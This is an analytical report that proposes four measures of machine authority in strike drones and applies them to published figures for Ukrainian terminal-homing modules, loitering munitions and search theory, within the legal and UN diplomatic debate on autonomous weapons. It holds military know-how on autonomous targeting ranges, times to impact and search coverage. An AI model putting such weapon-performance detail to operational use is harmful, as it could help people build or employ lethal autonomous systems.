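# Measuring machine authority in strike drones by loiter time, search area and target classes

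## How an attack is shared between operator and drone

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that attacks a target, usually by crashing into it with a warhead. The smallest are FPV (first-person view) drones, which an operator flies while watching the drone's camera feed. Loitering munitions are strike drones or missiles built to wait or circle over an area until a target appears. Armies have had loitering munitions since the 1990s, but strike drones became a mass weapon only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when both sides began to build cheap ones in very large numbers.

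At first the operators of these cheap drones did nearly everything themselves. Manufacturers have since moved parts of the work into software. Some drones can finish the last stretch of an attack on their own, and some can search for a target without a human pointing it out. A drone's machine authority is the set of choices about where, when and what to attack that it makes without a human confirming them. Four quantities help describe it: how long the drone flies unsupervised before impact, how large an area it searches, how long the search lasts, and how many kinds of object it may attack. They give a finer description than public debate, which often treats autonomy as a yes-or-no property.

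### One attack, step by step

Suppose a supply truck is driving along a road behind the front and a drone crew wants to destroy it. A person or a machine has to find the truck, identify it as a military truck, choose it over whatever else is on the road, steer the drone to it and strike. A person or a machine also has to call off the attack if the truck turns out to be an ambulance. Armed forces use a more detailed sequence for targets that appear at short notice, which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, lists in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The six steps in the truck example are enough to show what the operator does and what the drone does.

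With an operator-flown FPV drone, a human does all six. The crew may get a tip from a reconnaissance drone, but the operator sees the truck on the screen, judges that it is military, picks it, flies the drone into it, and can turn away until the last instant. The drone's electronics keep it level, but this automation adds no machine authority because it involves no choice about where, when or what to attack.

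Terminal homing is automatic steering onto a target during the last stretch of flight. The operator still finds, identifies and chooses the target, then marks it on the screen. Software then keeps the marked object in the camera picture and steers the drone into it. The operator can call off the attack as long as the radio link works. If the link fails after the target is marked, the drone continues the attack and the operator can no longer stop it.

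A drone that searches by itself takes over more of the attack, and people do their part earlier. One of Sari's examples is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. A crew can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any radar is. It orbits there, picks up radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. Before launch, people have judged that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match must be. After launch, the weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and selects a particular radar. It also aborts the attack by itself if the radar stops transmitting.

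Sari's other example is the SPICE-250, a guided weapon from the Israeli company Rafael. Before a strike, its software learns what types of target look like, then compares them with what the weapon's camera picks up. Sari argues that the machine's share is larger here because visible features stand in for the facts that make an object a lawful target. An air-defence radar can be located by the same activity that makes it worth attacking, but a truck's model doesn't show whether an army or a grocer is using it.

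| Step | Operator-flown FPV drone | Drone with terminal homing | Drone that searches by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator, or another crew that passes on a tip | Operator, or another crew that passes on a tip | Drone, inside an area that people set |
| Identify | Operator | Operator | People describe the kind of target before launch; software looks for a match |
| Choose | Operator | Operator, by marking one object | Software |
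| Steer | Operator | Software, once the operator has marked the object | Software |
| Strike | Operator | Software | Software |
| Call off | Operator, while the link holds | Operator, while the link holds; after that nobody | Operator, if there is a link; otherwise only preset rules |

Radio jamming is a main reason why these steps have moved onto the drone. An FPV operator depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying pictures back, and a jammer drowns out one or both with noise. The link is usually worst near the target, because defenders place jammers close to what they want to protect and because hills, trees and buildings block the operator's signal as the drone descends. Any steps that remain when the link fails must be done by software, or the attack fails. Terminal homing covers the last seconds. If jamming cuts the link before anyone has seen a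 target, software that only steers is no help, which creates pressure to automate finding, identifying and choosing the target as well. Some crews instead trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which gives up some range and agility but is unaffected by radio jamming and so keeps every step in human hands.

### The four measures

Unsupervised time (U) starts at the last moment a human could stop or redirect the drone, and hands-off time (H) starts at the last human command. Both end at impact. In an invented example, the operator marks a truck 10 seconds before impact and then only watches, and the link fails 4 seconds before impact. H is 10 seconds and U is 4 seconds. If the link had held until impact, H would still be 10 seconds, but U would be close to zero. U can never exceed H, because the last command must arrive while a human can still stop or redirect the drone.

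Search area can be measured in two ways. The authorised area is the ground within which the drone is permitted to pick a target, and the covered area is the ground its sensor has swept. A crew might authorise a box of 2 by 5 kilometres, and the drone might strike after sweeping 3 of those 10 square kilometres.

Search duration is the time during which the drone may pick a target itself. It starts when the software gains that permission and ends when the drone commits to a target or the permission lapses. Total flight time is nearly always longer, since the drone has to get to the area first. A drone that flies for 40 minutes and spends 25 of them reaching the search area has a search duration of at most 15 minutes. If it has no link after launch, its unsupervised time is the full 40 minutes.

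The number of target classes measures the range of objects a drone may attack. A target class is a kind of object, such as a truck or a radar, that the software can recognise and the drone may attack. The class is a human concept, but a sensor pattern called the target profile triggers the attack. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force.

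Under these definitions, the operator-flown drone in the table scores zero, or very nearly zero, on every measure. Terminal homing raises the time measures by some seconds but leaves the other three at zero, because the software is allowed to attack only the truck the operator has marked, however well it recognises trucks in general. Only a drone that searches by itself has an authorised area, a search duration and a list of target classes. Some cases fall in between. If homing software loses the truck behind a tree and locks onto a vehicle on the other side, it has in effect made a small search that nobody authorised.

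Unsupervised time also varies independently of the other measures. A drone could search 50 square kilometres for an hour and have almost no unsupervised time, because an operator was watching throughout, ready to abort. Another drone might have no permission to search at all, yet fly its last minute with no one able to intervene. Crews can also switch many drones between operating modes, which are settings that give the same drone more or less machine authority. Published scales of autonomy levels would have to reduce all of this to a single rank.

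### Where the measures come from

Lawyers, soldiers and diplomats have said for years that the people who use such weapons should limit time, area and target type.

Most writers start from the definition of an autonomous weapon in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes it as a system that, “once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator”. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that an operator in the directive is a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so “further intervention” means human intervention. The directive has a separate category, semi-autonomous weapons, for systems meant to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and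 terminal homing falls into this category.

The United States (2020) explained that it built these definitions around what it saw as the central issue, that people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets. That kind of test gives a yes or no answer. The directive's measurable limits are in a design requirement that systems complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend, and otherwise break off or get new input from the operator. The 2012 version had only the time frame, and the Department added the area in 2023.

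*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) considers target type as well as time and area. This joint study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross examines how much control people need to keep over autonomous weapons, and it sorts the means of control into three groups. Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict the type of target and the task, set limits in time and space, and allow for deactivation. Controls on the environment keep civilians out of the place where the weapon operates, or keep the weapon out of places with civilians. Controls through human–machine interaction let a user supervise the weapon and intervene. Authorised area, search duration and target classes belong to the first group, while unsupervised time belongs mostly to the third.

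In May 2021 the Red Cross formally asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it asked states to limit the types of target (for example, to objects that are military by nature), the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and the situations of use. It also asked states to require that humans supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time.

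The same items came up at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty for years. Its 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a later draft dated 18 December, is more specific. In it, the experts provisionally agreed that states should restrict the scale of an operation, including target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously. The draft also includes measures to confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and ensure that people can deactivate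 it in time. It uses “should” throughout, and no part of it is final until the whole text is agreed.

The December wording is good evidence of what states could accept at the time, but not of what is in the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026. In a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complains that a few delegations introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs disappeared.

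The adopted report does contain an agreed description of the weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, quotes it as covering a combination of weapons and technological components that “is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target”, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated some shared understandings, which are recorded in another United Nations machine transcript. One of them affects how to count target classes. If the people planning an attack have picked out a group of targets, such as a particular formation, they have made the choice. If they have only named a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still falls under the description. By that reading, a drone sent against three trucks that the crew has seen parked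 at a farm has no target classes, while a drone sent against trucks in general has one.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference took the next decision in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), a commentator who favours a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority of states backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word “negotiate”. In the early hours of 21 November the conference settled for a mandate to “elaborate, by consensus, an instrument”, without a reference to prohibitions and restrictions that had been in the text an hour or two earlier. Drafting continues until 2028, and the experts have yet to recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reported the outcome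 for the US broadcaster NPR as a failure to deliver binding rules.

### Why these bodies treat them as limits

All self-searching weapons strike in response to their surroundings. According to Boulanin and colleagues, users who activate such a weapon do not know which target it will strike, when, or where. Yet the law of armed conflict requires those users to be reasonably certain about the effects of an attack and able to limit them. They can narrow down the possible targets by limiting how long the weapon searches, where it searches and what types of target it may attack.

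The Red Cross has since tightened this argument in a position paper of October 2025, which Sari discusses in the Lieber Institute post. The Red Cross holds that only humans may judge whether an attack is lawful. Because a self-searching weapon selects its targets after activation, humans must judge beforehand that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time during its operation, would be lawful. Strict limits make such a broad judgement realistic.

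Sari thinks that an operator cannot make all the necessary legal judgements before launch. The duty to verify a target applies to the particular object that the weapon is about to hit. An operator may know before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but cannot know whether the object the drone later detects will be a launcher or an ice-cream van. The Red Cross holds that attackers must keep checking information during an attack, and once a drone that searches for its own targets is in the air, only the drone can do this. If legal judgements could never be delegated to a machine, no such weapon could be lawful, but the Red Cross does not draw that conclusion. Sari's alternatives are to return control to an operator before the strike, let the system make the assessment where it is good enough, or program it to break off the attack whenever the situation exceeds what it can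 handle.

Sari seems right about the timing, since nobody can verify an object before it has been found. But the limits still let people make part of the judgement beforehand. An operator who knows that a stretch of road has carried no civilian traffic for a week can rule out the ice-cream van without knowing anything about the individual truck. That knowledge becomes less reliable as the stretch gets longer and the hours pass, and it covers fewer possibilities as the list of target classes grows. So time, area and target type indicate how much of the judgement rests on what people already knew and how much on the software, whichever side is right about the law.

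### What a drone can do, may do and did

Each measure can have three different values for the same drone. Capability is what the hardware and software can do, permission is what the crew or commander has allowed for a mission, and use is what happened on one flight. For example, a drone might have enough battery to search for 30 minutes, have permission from its crew to search for 10, and find a truck after 2. Each figure could correctly be reported as the drone's search time, but the largest is 15 times the smallest. Use normally stays within permission, and permission within capability. A flight that breaks this order would be worth recording for that reason alone, for example if a navigation error carried the drone outside its permitted search area and it attacked something there.

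The Defense Department's clause on time frame and area concerns permission, since it ties the weapon to what the commander and operator intend, while the UN description concerns capability. In the United Nations transcript, the chair stressed that the words “is capable of” govern everything after them, and that neither the purpose of a design nor its primary function matters. On that reading, a drone with a search mode counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if its crews have only ever flown it by hand. A count of autonomous weapons based on the UN description would therefore overstate how much machine authority armies use, perhaps by a lot.

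Evidence can also make machine authority seem greater than it usually is. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* discusses a June 2026 New Scientist report that Ukrainian forces ran a one-off test of fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in mid-2024. The information came from the chief executive of a Ukrainian drone company. If the account is accurate, it shows that the capability existed and was used once, but not what Ukrainian commanders ordinarily permit.

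It is also not entirely clear which machines the values should describe. Earlier UN drafts described components as "functionally integrated", while the adopted text describes them only as "operating together". The chair said that the meaning was the same. Sari disputes this in EJIL: Talk!, arguing that in a networked force one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may strike, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. A strike drone that receives coordinates from a reconnaissance drone might have a tiny authorised area, while the pair searches a whole district. If no human confirms the coordinates before the strike drone receives them, the area to record is the one the pair searches.

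### Using the limits as measurements

None of the passages above contains a number, and the limits work as rules without one. A commander can comply with the US directive by judging that the time frame suits the mission. A measurement, however, needs a unit, a starting point and an end point, and the legal texts give none of these for "duration". The word could mean the whole flight, the search or the period when the drone is beyond human reach, so this report uses two measures, search duration and unsupervised time. It leaves out the number of engagements, which is on the December 2025 list, because a strike drone that destroys itself on impact can make only one. That number would matter for a drone that drops several bombs and flies home.

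A high value on any of the four measures does not show that a drone is more dangerous to civilians or that its software is good. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres of open sea for warships may put fewer civilians at risk than one that searches a town square for two minutes, even though the first drone's figures are more alarming. The difference comes from the surroundings, which Boulanin and colleagues treat as a separate group of controls and which none of the four measures captures. The software of a drone permitted to attack ten classes of object may also recognise most of them badly.

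The remaining difficulty is obtaining the values. A mission's limits are in its settings and orders, which armies rarely publish, and the November decision does not require them to. Manufacturers advertise what their drones can do, and a video or wreck occasionally shows something about a single flight. For most strike drones, outsiders can therefore expect to learn a fair amount about what the drone can do, a little about how it is used, and hardly anything about what it is allowed to do.

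## Seconds of flight after the last human control

Hands-off time is probably the easiest of these values to estimate from public information. Several Ukrainian companies make homing modules, small computers that add terminal homing to an ordinary FPV drone, and advertise the distance from which their product can finish an attack. Dividing that distance by the drone's speed gives a rough hands-off time. Unsupervised time is harder to estimate because it depends on when the radio link failed, and hardly anyone publishes that.

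### Two clocks on one attack

One flight in C. J. Chivers's New York Times report on Ukrainian drones (2025) shows how hands-off time differs from unsupervised time. Near the occupied village of Borysivka, a Ukrainian pilot aimed a drone at a building that a Russian drone team seemed to be using. The drone was a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Hands-off time began when the pilot flipped a switch and the software took over. Unsupervised time began later, when the drone lost its link to the crew on the way down. It kept going and hit an outside wall.

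The other flight was a test by NORDA Dynamics, the Ukrainian company that makes the Underdog homing module. A test pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving SUV, let go of the controller and watched the drone dive. Just before it reached the windshield, the pilot took over and banked away. Much as at Borysivka, software steered nearly the whole dive, but here the pilot could have stopped the attack until the last moment. If the pilot had let the drone hit, its unsupervised time would have been close to zero.

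Even with a perfect link, the time between the last human control and impact would not have been exactly zero, because a pilot needs time to notice a problem and react, and the drone needs time to turn. If this takes one second (an assumed figure), a drone flying at 100 km/h can no longer be diverted in its last 28 metres.

Some products let the operator step in while the drone steers itself. AV's *2025 Product Catalog* (2026) lists tap-to-target guidance and a wave-off function for the Switchblade, an American loitering munition, so the operator can tap a target on a tablet and still call off the attack afterwards. In Ukraine, operators can generally override their drones' autonomous functions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 think-tank study drawing on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

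Publicity material can blur the difference between hands-off time and unsupervised time. In June 2025, Kyiv Post reported that the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones had told customers that its Last Mile module takes control when communication is lost and strikes “Alone. Without you.” The announcement also lists an ability to abort missions in mid-flight. Both claims can be true if the abort works only while the link holds, or if the drone can abort by itself, but TAF doesn't explain which it means. The answer affects both measurements. The two times begin at practically the same moment if homing starts only when the link fails, but hands-off time is longer if the pilot starts homing earlier.

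A lost link can also be restored. TFL-1, a module from the Kyiv company The Fourth Law, has a cruise mode that keeps a jammed drone on course until the pilot regains control, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on Ukrainian weapons. An interruption that ends before the attack doesn't count towards unsupervised time. A drone might be out of contact for two minutes, reconnect, and still have an unsupervised time of three seconds.

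Cruise modes can also make hands-off time begin well before lock-on. Militarnyi's *Dwarf Engineering Presents Narsil Drone Homing Module* describes a 2025 demonstration of the module in which the drones flew themselves to a selected point and then homed in on the target the pilot had picked. If the pilot gives no further command after the cruise begins, the cruise counts as hands-off time. Three kilometres of cruise at 100 km/h would add 108 seconds.

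### From distance to seconds

For a drone that the pilot steers until lock-on, hands-off time is roughly

t = d / v

where d is the distance to the target at lock-on and v is the closing speed, meaning how fast the gap between drone and target shrinks. Dividing a speed in km/h by 3.6 converts it to metres per second. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and closes at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) takes 30 seconds to arrive. At 120 km/h it takes 15 seconds. From 2,000 metres at 100 km/h it takes 72 seconds.

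These times are not unusual for guided weapons. Yanushevsky's *Testing Guidance Laws Performance* puts the start of a missile's homing phase between tens of seconds and a few seconds before it meets its target. But the scene on the ground can change in a minute. Someone walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second covers about 20 metres in 15 seconds and about 100 metres in 72. The software can also go wrong in that time. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Washington research institute ISW, describes a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, that locked onto a vehicle, then diverted and hit debris.

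The same formula gives unsupervised time if d is the distance at which the link failed. A drone closing at 100 km/h that lost contact 150 metres from a parked truck would fly unsupervised for 5.4 seconds. Unsupervised time cannot exceed hands-off time.

Manufacturers usually publish a maximum lock-on distance, and often the drone's top speed. To estimate the flight time after lock-on, an outsider has to assume the actual lock-on distance, the approach speed, the target's movement and the wind. Using the maximum distance makes the estimate too long for a typical flight, because pilots will often lock on from closer in. The estimate will be too short if it uses the top speed, since a drone carrying a heavy warhead into a headwind flies more slowly.

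Estimated flight time is proportional to distance and inversely proportional to speed. A distance that is 20% too long therefore gives a time that is 20% too long. If the drone flies 20% slower than assumed, it takes 25% longer, and if it flies 20% faster, it takes 17% less time. Errors in distance and speed can compound. At 500 metres and 100 km/h, the estimate is 18 seconds, but an uncertainty of 20% in each input gives a range of 12 to 27 seconds.

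The choice of airframe alone makes a large difference. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a top speed of 80 km/h for the Lupynis-10, The Fourth Law's own FPV drone. Mezha's *A complex with FPV drones that can accelerate to 149 km/h* reports that top speed for the UD-10, which also has 10-inch propellers. At those speeds, the last 500 metres take 22.5 and 12 seconds respectively. If the drone held the same airspeed, a steady headwind of 10 metres per second, the highest wind speed TAF quotes for its module, would lengthen an 18-second approach to 28 seconds, and an equal tailwind would shorten it to 13.

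Moving targets cause the largest errors, because their speed adds to or subtracts from the drone's. A drone flying at 100 km/h that locks onto a truck 500 metres away reaches it in 13 seconds if the truck is driving towards it at 40 km/h, and in 30 seconds if the truck is driving away at the same speed. The formula becomes very sensitive to speed errors when the drone is chasing a target nearly as fast as itself. If the truck is fleeing at 80 km/h, the drone needs 90 seconds, but if the drone actually flies at 90 km/h, 10% slower than assumed, the time doubles to 180 seconds.

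### The distances that manufacturers publish

The Fourth Law publicly presented its TFL-1 module in July 2025. *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (Hubina, 2025) reports the company's claim that an on-board computer takes over for the last 500 metres. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan, November 2025), which summarises reporting by Le Monde, gives a range of 400 to 500 metres and quotes a soldier who saw the module track a moving target from 400 metres. The soldier's account is better evidence than the company's claim, though it describes a trial. If the target is stationary and the drone approaches at 60 to 120 km/h, the last 400 to 500 metres take 12 to 30 seconds of hands-off flight.

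The combat results are less helpful for measuring hands-off time because the reported hit rates don't include lock-on distances. Velhan reports that one unit's first 10 launches with TFL-1 all hit, while a pilot in another unit said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a hit rate of around 80% for the Lupynis-10. A unit that waited to lock on until its drones were 100 metres from the target could have an excellent hit rate but a hands-off time of only four or five seconds.

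Militarnyi's *Mass Production of Last Mile Drone Homing Modules Will Be Launched* gives TAF's Last Mile module a homing distance of 500 metres for stationary targets, with the drone flying at up to 120 km/h, and 150 metres for moving ones. Applying the 500 metres to a moving truck would overstate hands-off time by more than a factor of three. The module also has a limit of 60 km/h for moving targets, which Militarnyi takes to be the target's speed. Khomenko and Frolova, in *Ukraine to Mass-Produce “Last Mile” Smart Drone System*, write only of “tracking speeds”, which could equally mean the drone's. If Militarnyi is right and the drone flies at 120 km/h, the last 150 metres take 3 seconds when the target is approaching at 60 km/h and 9 seconds when it is fleeing at that speed.

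Later modules can finish an attack from farther away. Chivers reports that early versions of Underdog could do so from 400 metres, and that the fifth version of the software extended this to 2,000 metres in summer 2025. DroneXL (2026) repeats both numbers. In November 2026, InternetUA's *Українська NORDA Dynamics показала систему оптичної навігації для БПЛА* (2026), citing an interview with NORDA's chief executive, reported that the updated system can lock onto and follow moving targets at up to 2 kilometres in good weather. A forthcoming version will highlight possible targets on the pilot's screen while the link holds, but the pilot will still have to approve the strike, and hands-off time would start at that approval.

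These reports of 2 kilometres for Underdog all seem to go back to NORDA, so their number doesn't make the figure more certain. Chivers watched the module follow an SUV for half an hour whatever its driver tried, but the SUV was less than a mile away, alone, slow and in full daylight. The CSIS study, a partial check based on other interviews, found that the range at which drone software recognises targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 in optimal conditions. Recognising a kind of object differs from following one that a pilot has marked, but both depend on how many pixels the target fills in the camera image. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), which covers the same study, reports that software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres after a human has selected the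 target. Two kilometres is therefore best read as a maximum for good weather.

The Fourth Law has also extended its range. In July 2026 DroneXL reported on the Kolibri 10 Advance, a TAF drone with a TFL-1 module. The companies say the pilot can designate a target from up to 1,000 metres, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. A drone with the Lupynis-10's top speed would never catch such a vehicle from behind. A drone flying at 120 km/h would take 90 seconds to catch it from 1,000 metres behind, or 18 seconds to reach it from the same distance if the vehicle were coming towards the drone.

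The table applies the same two closing speeds to each published maximum so that the modules can be compared. The times for moving targets are only illustrative, for the reasons above.

| Module | Date of figure | Maximum lock-on distance | Time at 60 km/h | Time at 120 km/h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog, early versions | Before summer 2025 | 400 m | 24 s | 12 s | Chivers |
| Last Mile, stationary target | June 2025 | 500 m | 30 s | 15 s | Militarnyi |
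| Last Mile, moving target | June 2025 | 150 m | 9 s | 4.5 s | Militarnyi |
| TFL-1 | July 2025 | 500 m | 30 s | 15 s | Hubina |
| Underdog, fifth version | Summer 2025 | 2,000 m | 120 s | 60 s | Chivers |
| TFL-1 on the Kolibri 10 Advance | July 2026 | 1,000 m | 60 s | 30 s | DroneXL |
| Underdog, updated system, moving target | November 2026 | 2,000 m | 120 s | 60 s | InternetUA |

The maximum hands-off time of these modules has clearly grown, from well under half a minute to a minute or more. It is less clear how much it has grown in ordinary use. At the end of 2025, Chivers found that drones under full human control were still far more common than those with homing software, so hands-off time in most strikes was close to zero.

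### When the pilot keeps the throttle

It can be unclear which human command to count as the last, as with the LITAVR interceptor. The Ukrainian company F-Drones builds it mainly to ram other drones in the air, although it can also strike ground targets. In *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains that in the last phase of flight the pilot controls only the speed while the software does everything else. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, on the news site Censor.NET, adds that the operator starts the attack by pressing a button, usually from up to 2 kilometres away depending on the weather, and can still control the thrust and detonate the drone remotely after that.

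Each throttle adjustment counts as a command, so if the pilot adjusts the speed until the end, hands-off time is about zero, even though software has steered for 2 kilometres. With a working link, unsupervised time is also close to zero, because the pilot can blow up the drone before it arrives. Both values are correct, but neither measures how much of the flying the software did. For a drone like this, it makes sense to also record how long the software steered and which controls the pilot kept.

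That duration is uncertain because the published top speeds differ. The ministry gives 350 km/h and Censor.NET gives 300. An interceptor would cover 2,000 metres to a hovering target in 21 or 24 seconds. The discrepancy matters more when the interceptor chases its target, as it usually does. If the target flies away at an assumed 180 km/h, the closing speed is 170 or 120 km/h, and the automatic steering lasts 42 or 60 seconds.

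### The defence ministry's test

Nearly all the distances so far come from companies that sell the modules. The best public evidence from a buyer is a test that Ukraine's defence ministry ran with Brave1, the country's defence innovation cluster, and announced in September 2026. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the ministry describes it as the first large-scale test of automatic guidance under a single scenario with clear criteria.

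Seven companies took part. They used multirotor drones with propellers of more than 10 inches and a payload of at least 2 kilograms. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

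The test is evidence that several manufacturers' drones can guide themselves to a moving vehicle from 500 metres, more than three times the distance TAF advertised for moving targets in June 2025. It isn't evidence that they can do so from 2 kilometres, which was the length of the whole flight. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) makes clear that the pilots let go of the controls when the drones acquired the vehicle. The ministry published neither the drones' speed nor the vehicle's. Assuming the drones flew at 60 to 120 km/h and the vehicle drove at 30 km/h, the last 500 metres would take between 12 and 60 seconds, depending mostly on whether the vehicle was driving toward the drones or away from them.

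Three attempts also reveal little about how reliable a module is. One that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 80% of the time would pass about 90% of the time. The combined result is more informative. If all seven modules hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be only about 1 in 16, so most of them probably hit more often than that, at least on a test range. The ministry doesn't say whether the tests included jamming.

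It is also not entirely clear whether the pilot or the software found the vehicle. According to the ministry, the drone had to "detect and acquire" it, and LB.ua writes that the drones had to acquire it independently. The ministry also insists that a human still decides whether to strike. If the pilot marked the vehicle, this was ordinary terminal homing. If the software picked it out of the camera picture, the drone searched for perhaps a few seconds. With one vehicle as the intended target, the difference would hardly affect the result, but on a busy road it would determine which vehicle the drone hits.

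The length of unsupervised flight in the test is unknown. The pilots took their hands off the controls, but neither account mentions whether they could have taken over again, as NORDA's test pilot did. The ministry also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026. Without a starting number, that figure shows fast growth but not how common such strikes are, or how long before impact the pilots released the controls.

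### Drones that nobody can recall

Some drones have no radio link after launch. A crew enters the coordinates of a building, and the drone flies there and crashes into it. Both clocks then run for the whole flight. The Lupynis-10 normally flies under a pilot's control, but its published range of 30 kilometres and top speed of 80 km/h can be used to estimate how long such a flight might last. A drone that covered this distance without a link would be beyond recall for at least 22.5 minutes, 60 times as long as it would take to fly the last 500 metres.

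Yet its software would choose less than one might expect from the larger number, because a human picked the exact building and the drone is not permitted to attack anything else. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares such weapons to an arrow with stabilisers that keep it on the archer's course. The archer no longer controls the arrow, but it still goes where the archer intended. Devitt's examples are Tomahawk cruise missiles and loitering munitions that continue towards a target a human has selected.

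If a jammer cuts the link 10 seconds before impact and the software is then allowed to hit any military vehicle in view, the drone chooses a target in those seconds, which a drone flying to stored coordinates never does.

A long unsupervised flight matters even when the target is fixed, because the facts behind the decision to attack can change. Devitt argues that control over a projectile depends on the time between the human decision and its consequences, and on what could change in that time. In one of Devitt's examples, a child walks into a building after someone has targeted it. If the link works, an operator who sees the child can call off the attack. After 22 minutes without a link, the crew's knowledge of who is inside is at least 22 minutes old, however precisely they chose the building.

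Unsupervised time could become harder to interpret in future versions of the same product. NORDA's chief executive, Nazar Bihun, told InternetUA's source that the company plans to combine navigation without GPS, target recognition and homing, and to reach fully autonomous strike missions in early 2027. If these missions run without a link, unsupervised time could rise from about a minute to the entire flight. It would rise by just as much if the company only added flight to stored coordinates, so readers also need the authorised area and the number of target classes to tell which change has occurred.

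## The size of the area searched

The authorised area distinguishes a drone that may hit only a particular building from one that may hit any truck it finds in a district. News reports and advertisements often give a different area without making this clear.

### Camera view, covered area and authorised area

Suppose a drone's camera sees a patch of ground 200 metres wide and 150 metres long, an area of 0.03 square kilometres. As the drone flies, the camera sweeps a strip 200 metres wide. The strip's width is the drone's swath width, and the ground within it is the covered area. The crew may have authorised a box of 10 square kilometres, more than 300 times the area the camera sees at any moment.

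As long as the drone never passes over the same ground twice,

covered area = w × v × t

where w is the swath width, v is the speed over the ground and t is the time spent searching. At 110 km/h, a drone travels 18.3 kilometres in 10 minutes. With a swath of 200 metres, it covers about 3.7 square kilometres. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, a US Air Force thesis, uses the same relationship. The searched area grows in each short interval by the interval times the speed times the width of the sensor's footprint.

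Swath width is usually the hardest of the three inputs to find. A camera may show a much wider strip than the one in which the software can recognise a truck, and advertisements seldom give either width. Readers can still use the formula to spot implausible claims. For example, a drone flying at 110 km/h would need a swath of about 545 metres, with no overlap between passes, to cover 10 square kilometres in 10 minutes.

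No formula gives the authorised area, because people set it before launch and the flight may not reveal it. A drone that finds a truck after two minutes has covered at most 0.7 of its authorised 10 square kilometres. The crew had still accepted an attack anywhere in those 10, so the authorised area is a better measure of machine authority than the area covered. Ground that the camera sweeps on the way to the authorised area doesn't count towards either figure, because the drone isn't allowed to pick a target there.

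### The chance of finding a target

The two areas together give a rough idea of how likely the drone is to come across a target. The usual starting point is the random-search formula from search theory, which Bernard Koopman and others developed in the 1940s to help the US Navy find ships:

P = 1 − exp(−wvt / A)

Here A is the authorised area, and wvt is the covered area from the first formula, before subtracting any overlap. If one target is somewhere in a 10-square-kilometre box, the chance of finding it in 10 minutes of searching is 1 − exp(−0.367), or about 31%.

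The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* derives the formula by cutting the flight path into n short pieces, scattered independently over the area. It assumes that the target stands still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. Each piece sweeps an area of wvt/n, so the chance of missing the target on one piece is 1 − wvt/(nA). Raising this to the power n gives the chance of missing it on every piece, which approaches exp(−wvt/A) as n grows. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives P.

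A perfect sensor on neat parallel tracks would do better, with a 37% chance of finding the target in the same 10 minutes. The gap widens as the search goes on. By 27 minutes, when the drone has flown far enough to cover the whole box once, the chance is 100% on perfect tracks and 63% on a random path. The Coast Guard text treats random search as a lower bound for an organised search, but also as a reasonable estimate for many real ones, because navigation errors and moving targets disrupt planned tracks.

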